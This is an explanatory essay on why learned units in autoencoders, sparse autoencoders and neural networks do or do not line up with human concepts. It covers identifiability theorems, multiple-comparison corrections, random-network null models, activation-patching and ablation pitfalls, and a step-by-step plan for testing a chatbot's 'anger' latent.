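An objective has a *symmetry* if its value stays the same under some change to the solution. For example, rotating a plain autoencoder's code leaves the objective unchanged if the decoder undoes the rotation. To single out one set of units, something has to *break* the symmetry by favouring some of these equally good solutions over the rest. The units are then readable if the favoured axes are also ones that people use, but breaking the symmetry doesn't guarantee this, and a match may be luck.

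In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general rule for how much ambiguity remains about the hidden concepts from which a renderer produces data. A change to the concepts can go undetected only if the changed concepts still have a distribution that the model allows and some allowed renderer can compensate for the change. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes that meet both conditions.

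Suppose we know that two factors are spread evenly over a square centred on zero, and that the renderer is linear. A transformation of the factors is then undetectable only if it keeps them evenly spread over the same square and a linear renderer can compensate for it. Many nonlinear maps preserve the even spread, but no linear renderer can compensate for them. A linear renderer can compensate for any rotation, but most rotations move the square's corners. Only eight transformations meet both conditions: the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees (including the one that changes nothing) and four reflections. They only reorder the factors or flip their signs. If the factors instead form a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation meets both conditions, which is the Gaussian ambiguity again.

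Word embeddings don't need a tie-breaker, because people read the offsets between vectors, which Korchinski and colleagues trace to attributes that affect co-occurrence separately.

### Where the preferred axes come from

A **penalty** is the most explicit way to break a symmetry. With two coefficients, the codes whose penalty |a₁| + |a₂| equals 1 form a diamond, which has the same eight symmetries as a square. The penalty also encodes a specific claim about the world, that few causes are active at once, which other people can dispute.

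If the claim is true, the data can determine the whole dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar rederive a classic theorem that the dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its directions, if three conditions hold. The conditions are that no more than s directions are ever active at once, that every set of s directions can be active together, and that any 2s directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Ordinary SAEs don't enforce the independence condition, but a researcher can check it on the finished dictionary.

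The artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs nearly met these conditions. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so the theorem allows 50 active features, and the data had about 20. The true dictionary was therefore essentially the only exact solution, yet three of the four SAEs missed nearly all of it. The theorem applies only to dictionaries that fit the data perfectly. Those SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance, and many wrong dictionaries can evidently fit that well.

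The β-VAE's axes come from an approximation, the use of uncorrelated noise, which Zietlow and colleagues call a "convenient but uninformed choice". Nobody proposed this approximation as a theory of images, so for years nobody asked what properties images must have for it to work.

**Data preparation** can help select among solutions that fit the objective equally well, either indirectly or directly. Whitening does so indirectly, by removing the differences in variance that would favour PCA's axes, so that the long tails determine the choice. Image alterations do so directly. Random recolouring, for example, penalises codes that record colour.

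When the bias comes from the **architecture**, its source is usually the activation function. Networks apply ReLU to each coordinate separately, which doesn't commute with rotation. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The coordinate axes are therefore special before any training begins. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether this affects what networks learn by using activation functions that favour other directions. The activations clustered around those directions instead of the coordinate axes.

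Engineers can also add an axis on purpose. In a transformer, attention depends on dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, so rotating both sets together doesn't change attention. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) adds a fixed direction with no preset meaning, and models learn to use it as a preferred axis. Punctuation tended to line up with it, though far less in one run where the addition made the model worse at logic puzzles.

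The **choice of target** explains most of the success with grid cells. Non-negativity turns waves into hexagons, but only because the modellers' place cells already favoured waves of one wavelength. Dorrell and Whittington add that when such models produce several modules, the relation between the modules seems to depend on how the program divides up space numerically. Choosing k in k-means similarly, but more crudely, fixes the number of clusters in advance.

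If nothing else favors one of several equally good solutions, chance determines which one training finds. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its dictionary directions are still near their random starting values. They suspect that small adjustments to an arbitrary dictionary are enough to fit the activations. That would help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries.

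Some failures don't involve a tie between solutions. If data come from a finite Gaussian mixture, the components are unique up to their order. The false personality types in skewed data arose because a single skewed group doesn't follow a single Gaussian. In such a case, the best fit can be unique and still describe groups that don't exist.

### From a repeatable answer to a true one

Networks trained from different seeds often learn similar internal representations, and Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. The theorem covers two runs whose outputs agree on every input and whose layers after the one of interest preserve distances. In each run, the distance between two inputs' internal vectors then equals the distance between their outputs. The outputs are the same in both runs, so the internal distances are too, and the two sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation,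 a reflection or a shift.

Real layers distort distances. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the mismatch between the two runs is at most a constant times

√(2L + L²).

For L = 0.01 this is 0.14, and for L = 0.1 it is 0.46, so the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoders could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion agreed more closely, as the theorem predicts.

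The condition on distances matters because models with identical outputs can have different internal representations. Sevetlidis (2026) shows this in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* by adding a coordinate, such as the brightness of the background, to a classifier's internal representation and having the final layers ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but a probe of the representation will now detect the brightness. Nelson's condition rules this out because layers that ignore a coordinate shrink distances along it to zero.

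So far the theorem gives only repeatability. To show that the method recovers the true factors, Nelson and colleagues in effect treat those factors as the code from one more run. Their recipe, an autoencoder followed by ICA, therefore requires the real renderer to roughly preserve distances, in addition to perfect reconstruction and independent, non-Gaussian factors. Engineers can regularise a network to push it towards preserving distances, but they can't do the same to the real renderer. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition on the renderer is hard to test.

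*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) does not assume that factors are statistically independent. It defines them by how they affect the data, however often they occur together. Its strictest criterion is that no pixel responds to more than one factor. If the learned decoder also meets this criterion, and no factor splits into smaller parts that meet it, then the learned code has a separate block of coordinates for each true factor. Under this criterion, a ball and a box are two factors, but the ball's colour and position usually belong to one block, because both change the pixels at the ball's edge. The theorem would therefore recover the objects without separating their properties.

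Shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion all violate the strict criterion, so Matthes and colleagues offer weaker ones:

- Two factors may affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither affects every pixel that the other does. This fails for an object visible only in a mirror. The proof also adds conditions on how sparse the learned decoder is.
- Any mixing of the factors must increase the number of pixels that the coordinates affect. Suppose two factors affect 10 pixels each and share 4. A mixture of them affects at least the 12 unshared pixels, even if the effects on the shared ones cancel perfectly. If they share 6, a mixture might affect only 8, and the sparsest code could be the wrong one.
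- The factors' effects must add up without interacting. Semi-transparent objects can meet this condition, but only if their colours mix exactly additively and nothing refracts. Here the proof also needs the renderer to be nonlinear enough.

β-VAE exploits the factors' perpendicular effects, but this property alone is not enough to recover the factors. Matthes and colleagues point out that without assumptions about how the factors are distributed, even a renderer that exactly preserves distances determines them only up to a linear map and a shift.

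*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) covers renderers that are discontinuous or give the same output for different inputs. The renderer is piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network, and the hidden variables follow a Gaussian mixture. Wu's three conditions each remove a source of ambiguity. *Domain contrast* means that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself. *Mechanism contrast* means that every piece has a boundary in the data at which it alone switches on or off. *Interaction contrast* means that no two combinations of a cluster and a piece produce the same Gaussian in the data.

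A variable z whose density is symmetric around 0, with equal peaks at −1 and 1, shows why domain contrast matters. Suppose the renderer applies one rule when z is between −1 and 1 and another outside that range. A second renderer could replace z with −z in the outer rule only. Since z and −z are equally likely, both renderers produce the same distribution of data, but they differ in which inner and outer values lie on the same side. Making one peak taller would break the symmetry, and the two renderers would then produce different distributions.

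A near-symmetry is almost as bad in practice. In a one-dimensional example, Wu calculated how many observations a test needs to tell the true renderer from a rival. The number rose from 29 to 29,211 as the mixture came closer to having a symmetry.

Under all three conditions, the data determine the renderer and the hidden distribution up to a linear map and a shift, which still allows a rotation. To recover individual coordinates, Wu has to assume, roughly, that they are independent within each cluster. Interaction contrast has to hold for both the learned model and the true process. The other two conditions concern only the true process, so, as Wu writes, "no training objective can supply what the true pair lacks." The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit and as many hidden variables as measurements, so it doesn't cover photographs generated by a handful of factors.

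### Why the axes match human concepts

None of these theorems refers to human concepts, so a method could recover the true factors of a process and return quantities that nobody has a word for. Several explanations are possible for why the units so often have obvious names, and different cases support different ones.

The idea that proxy objectives succeed because the world contains **independent causes**, which people and algorithms both find, has less support than it seems to. ICA does separate a voice from music by relying on their independence. But β-VAE failed on Zietlow's altered images even though their factors were still independent, so its earlier successes can't have come from independence. In language, many concepts aren't independent. Every dog is an animal, for example, and sparse autoencoders handle such pairs badly. A version of the idea in which causes *act* separately, whether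 or not they occur separately, fits word embeddings better, at least for grammatical relations such as plurals.

**Sparse events** better explain edge filters and much of what SAEs find. Most things are absent most of the time, and a word for something is useful partly because it doesn't apply to everything. Sparsity fits language especially well because, as Heap and colleagues pointed out, a rare word is already a concept. But sparse features don't always have existing names, and people had to invent a technical vocabulary to describe edge filters.

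Another reason is **human-designed datasets**. A program drew every image in dSprites and Shapes3D from a list of inputs such as wall colour and object size, so the factors had names before the images existed. This reason has the most direct experimental support, because the scores collapsed when Zietlow and colleagues removed the convenient alignment. It applies more loosely to other data. Psychologists write questionnaires to measure traits they have already named, photographers put the main object in the frame, and text consists of words, which are already human categories. The random networks support the point about text most clearly, since they had learned nothing and still gave latents that people could label.

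**Shared tasks** may also explain why networks resemble brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests that the two become similar because they face similar tasks and data. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints of a task can explain why even single units agree. Thousands of networks have learned to track position without developing grid cells, so that task alone doesn't guarantee them. But Dorrell and Whittington conclude that models do produce several aligned grid-cell modules when they combine position tracking (path integration), a nonlinear measure of how well the code distinguishes positions, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. If they are right, it takes several constraints together to make a brain and a network agree.

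The least flattering reason is that people **select** which results to publish. In Ye and colleagues' blind inspection, 9 of 50 SAE latents responded to a recognisable concept. At that rate, a dictionary of 100,000 latents would contain about 18,000 good examples, more than enough for any paper, even though most latents would be obscure. Selection clearly contributed to the biased analogies that researchers found by searching down a list of answers, and to the DINO outlines that came from the best attention head. But it can't explain everything, because nearly all of the 192 patterns in the 1996 sparse coding study became small striped patches.

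## How to test whether an interpretable unit is a coincidence

Comparing many units with many concepts, like picking only the best examples, can make meaningless units seem meaningful. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with 10,000 latents on a company's chatbot for customer complaints. She compares every latent with 200 concepts, such as anger, refunds and politeness. She counts a correlation as a match if luck would produce one that strong only once in 1,000 tries (p = 0.001). That makes 2 million comparisons, so she should expect about 2,000 matches even if no latent is related to any concept. If the comparisons are independent, about 1,800 latents will get at least one label by luck.

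### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false match at 5 per cent, the researcher needs p below 0.05/2,000,000, or 0.000000025. With 1,000 texts, this raises the correlation she needs from about 0.10 to about 0.18, so strong matches still pass easily. A more lenient method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported matches that are false. If 5,000 pairings pass the original threshold and about 2,000 of those are due to chance, the rate is 40 per cent, and she can tighten the threshold until it falls to 5 per cent.

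The best-known warning about not correcting for multiple comparisons comes from brain scanning. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 small volumes of the scan, called voxels. At p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, and several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. After correction, no voxels were significant, even when the researchers relaxed the threshold to 25 per cent.

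Many neuroscientists had relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size instead. In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels almost always produced "active" clusters from pure noise. They also point out an error that correction doesn't fix. If the researcher picks the latent that correlates most with anger and then reports that correlation, the figure is too high, because she is more likely to pick a latent whose correlation was raised by chance. She needs new texts to measure it fairly.

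Correcting for multiple comparisons also guards only against chance correlations. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.006 passes even the Bonferroni threshold, and it could arise just because angry customers write longer messages.

### A dead salmon made of random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A "dead salmon" is an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an early language model, with random weights, and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, deliberately uncorrected). A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

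A correction should remove those correlations. The probe is more troublesome, because random layers pass on information about which words a sentence contains, so it can beat chance for a real but uninteresting reason. The paper therefore replaces chance with a stricter comparison. The researcher repeats the analysis on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

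In a test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT, every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference. Another test used a probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M. Using only the trained word vectors, the probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location, and it still explained 38 per cent after those vectors passed through random layers. The trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training the layers added some location information, though most of it was already in the word vectors.

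Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048 for one claim chosen in advance. Testing 10,000 latents separately with a Bonferroni correction would require about 200,000 networks. It is more practical to record the highest score among all latents in each random network and compare the trained network's latent scores with those maximums.

The paper separates four failures that people often lump together:

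- **Estimation error** covers results that change with the sample, seed or settings, as well as missing corrections.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when PCA describes a dinosaur's outline with straight axes.
- **Non-identifiability** means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with rotated codes.
- **Claim mismatch** occurs when a researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by showing that a probe can read sentiment and reporting that the network computes it.

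Ordinary statistics handles estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper regards as the deeper problem.

### Matching the null model to the claim

A good null model lacks the claimed property but keeps everything else that might produce the same score. The personality study's null was inadequate because it removed the correlations between traits as well as any personality types. Since the right null depends on the claim, different claims about the "anger" latent need different nulls.

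| Null model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among the texts | The match is luck |
| Random directions in the same activations | Any direction would have done as well |
| Trained word vectors followed by random layers | The later layers added nothing |
| SAE with a frozen random part | That part of the SAE didn't need training |

These nulls can reveal tests that are too easy and structure that is inherited, but they can miss accidental alignment. Suppose 90 per cent of angry messages and 10 per cent of calm ones are in capitals. A latent that detects capitals will identify anger with 90 per cent accuracy, and may beat every null in the table. On new messages, where half of the angry ones and half of the calm ones are in capitals, its accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

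The altered Shapes3D images were a similar test of β-VAE, since they kept the factors but removed a convenient alignment. This kind of test can only remove coincidences that somebody has thought of. It also requires data in which the concepts vary separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that if sentiment and topic always change together, the data can't show whether a model represents them separately.

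### A neuron with three meanings

Testing a unit on a second dataset can overturn its label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

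The researchers then inspected sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, 82 per cent of the sets from random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real, but neurons produced them no more often than random directions did. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

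The explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each supplies different neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, but some of these trends held in only one dataset.

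Testing the unit on several datasets detects this illusion, though a label that holds in all of them may still reflect a bias they share. Researchers should also check examples that activate the unit only weakly. Ronge and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's researchers that some of a latent's other meanings may be "hiding in low activations".

### New seeds, new objectives and hard negatives

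Retraining with a new seed shows whether a unit depended on the random starting weights. A unit that recurs may still not reflect real structure, because every run has the same biases. For example, k-means can split one long cloud of points in half on every run. Failure to recur doesn't prove that a unit is a coincidence either, since two small dictionaries might contain different real features. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose matching latents across seeds and checking whether they have the same effect on the model's behaviour, with unmatched latents as a control.

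Training with a different objective can reveal that the original objective built in the result. Grid cells disappeared when modellers changed the simulated place cells, whereas edge filters still appeared after many changes of learning rule. If a unit appears under both objectives, it more likely comes from the data than from the objective. But both objectives may share a hidden choice, such as whitening, that produces the unit, and structure inherited from the text could remain however many times the objective is changed.

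The label is a prediction about texts the researcher hasn't seen, and neither kind of retraining tests it. Some of the most useful texts for testing it are *hard negatives*, which look like examples of the concept but aren't. For anger, these could be a calm question about an anger-management course, a delighted review in capitals and a polite complaint. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a label may fit several latents equally well, so the researcher should also check that it distinguishes this latent from similar ones.

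A test with equal numbers of positive and negative texts can overstate how reliably a latent indicates a rare concept. Suppose a latent activates on 95 per cent of angry passages and 1 per cent of others. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 97 per cent. But if only one passage in 1,000 is angry, then 100,000 passages include 100 angry ones and 99,900 others. The latent activates on 95 of the angry passages and 999 of the others, so more than nine tenths of its activations are on passages that aren't angry.

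Even perfect predictions would not show that the chatbot uses the latent. For that, the researcher has to change it and see what happens.

### How a successful edit can mislead

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on one input, stores an activation, and inserts it while the model processes another input. If a model reading "The Colosseum is in" answers "Paris" after receiving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that activation seems to carry the location. A finer version replaces the activation along only one direction **v**, of length 1:

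h′ = h_B + (**v**·h_A − **v**·h_B) **v**.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The input reaches the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and although it depends on h₂, h₂ is always 0. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, even though h₃ is still 1. The patch adds to h₂ half the difference between the two inputs' h₁ values, which creates a new route. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output.

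They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off just as John is giving a bottle of milk to someone. The model completes it with "Mary". Part of the mechanism is a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for directions that carry this signal by optimising a direction until patching along it changed the answer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means the average preference reversed.

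| What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best single direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best single direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

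In the feed-forward layer, one direction had far more effect than the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the model doesn't use. In the residual stream, which carries the running total of all layers' outputs from one layer to the next, removing the unused part made little difference. The search for a direction is also a proxy objective, because it rewards any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the unedited model uses it.

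In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. They also argue that removing the ignored part can make the right direction look wrong. In the toy network, removing it from h₃ shortens the vector, and the patch then moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

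That calculation leaves the vector at its shortened length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and once rescaled, this one moves the output all the way to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the natural route in this example. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden numbers makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one.

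Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Patching the whole layer didn't help, which is more informative. Unless two parts of the layer carry the signal and cancel each other, which Makelov and colleagues find implausible, the unedited model isn't sending the signal through that layer.

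With an SAE, there is another source of false effects. Replacing an activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change,

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where D is the dictionary and z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit. An edit that changes no latent then leaves the model exactly as it was. A large edit can still put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

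### How a failed ablation can mislead

*Ablation* means switching a component off. A component can matter even if ablating it doesn't change the model's behaviour, because another component may do the same job. Suppose a chatbot has two components, A and B, that each turn on when the customer is angry, and it apologises if either is on. Switching off A or B alone changes nothing, but switching off both stops the apologies.

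*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a circuit of this kind to show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple and reproduce the behaviour equally well. A researcher can settle the question by switching on each component separately while the customer is calm. Either one triggers an apology, so the full explanation has to include both. In this example the researcher already knows which components to test, but finding them in a large model is hard.

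Language models can also compensate after a component is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer changed its behaviour to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might have taught them to cope with missing units.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

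In their survey of SAE research, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes what the unit responds to | It fits selected examples | It predicts activity on unseen positives and negatives | It survives hard negatives and separates the unit from similar ones |
| The unit predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Success on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Success on new kinds of data, with checks for confounding and leaked answers |
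| The model uses the unit | Edits without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |
| Editing the unit controls the model | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Comparison with equally tuned alternatives, and tests of robustness and persistence |

Under this scheme, a typical auto-interpretability score is moderate evidence for a label. Even the highest grade in the first row wouldn't show that training mattered, because the "trainers" latent from an untrained network could receive it.

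Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. If a researcher can predict from a layer when a model will refuse harmful requests, she has an association, and can claim that refusal is readable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, she has an interventional result for the prompts she tested. That doesn't show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new ways of tricking the model. The third rung concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt. She still has to decide what to hold fixed, and the result is weak evidence about other prompts.

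In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false findings.

Their account also explains why results that hold in one experiment often fail elsewhere. The evidence usually fits several explanations that agree on the tested data but may disagree on new data. If the "anger" latent could be tracking either anger or capital letters, and the test messages never separate the two, nobody can predict how it will respond to an angry message in lower case. Joshi and colleagues make the same point against researchers who care only whether a method works on a practical test task. Success on that task justifies a broader claim only if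 it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail in real use.

### Testing one latent from start to finish

Suppose latent 812 matched anger best among the chatbot's 10,000 latents. The researcher claims that it represents the customer's anger and that the chatbot uses it to decide whether to apologise. She could test this as follows.

1. **Write down both claims and what would refute them.** She sets aside fresh messages before doing anything else, because she chose latent 812 for its high score on the old ones. With one latent and one concept fixed in advance, she no longer needs to correct for 2 million comparisons.
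2. **Test the label.** She collects emails, chats and reviews, balances anger against capitals, length and topic, and adds hard negatives. She includes messages that activate the latent weakly, and reports how many false alarms to expect at the real frequency of anger.
3. **Run the matching null models.** She trains SAEs on 20 copies of the chatbot with its trained word vectors and random layers, and picks the best "anger" latent from each in the same way. If these do as well as latent 812 on the fresh messages, the label may stand, but she has no evidence that the chatbot's later layers learned anything about anger.
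4. **Retrain the SAE.** She uses several new seeds and a different sparsity rule, and looks for a latent that responds to the same messages. If none appears, she reports that the unit depends on the dictionary.
5. **Edit the latent in both directions.** She raises it in calm messages and lowers it in angry ones, using values that occur naturally and keeping the reconstruction error in place. She compares the change in apologies with the effect of random directions of the same size, and checks whether the answers also become longer or less accurate.
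6. **Check the route.** She patches the whole layer between angry and calm versions of the same complaint. If latent 812 has an effect and the whole layer has none, she suspects an artificial route. If lowering the latent does nothing, she lowers similar latents with it before calling it irrelevant.
7. **Keep only the claim that survives.** If the label passes and the edits work, but the route remains doubtful, she can say that latent 812 detects anger in these kinds of message and that raising it produces apologies. She can't say that the chatbot normally apologises because of it.

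### When full testing costs too much

Nobody could do this for all 10,000 latents, and a researcher still looking for ideas might reasonably object to doing it for one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. For other work, it argues that the checks needn't take much computing. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes little, researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and 20 random networks are enough for a basic test.

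That answer is more convincing for probes than for SAEs. A probe takes little time to train, but step 3 requires 20 new SAEs, each of which may take as much compute as the original. The researcher can avoid most of this computation by running the quicker tests first. A few dozen hard negatives would expose a capitals detector within an hour, so she would not need to train the other SAEs.

The exemption also applies only while the work is exploratory. A label such as "anger" is harmless in a list of ideas to follow up. But if the company uses latent 812 to decide which customers get a call from a person, it is assuming that the label holds for messages nobody has tested, and a furious customer who types politely in lower case may never get the call.
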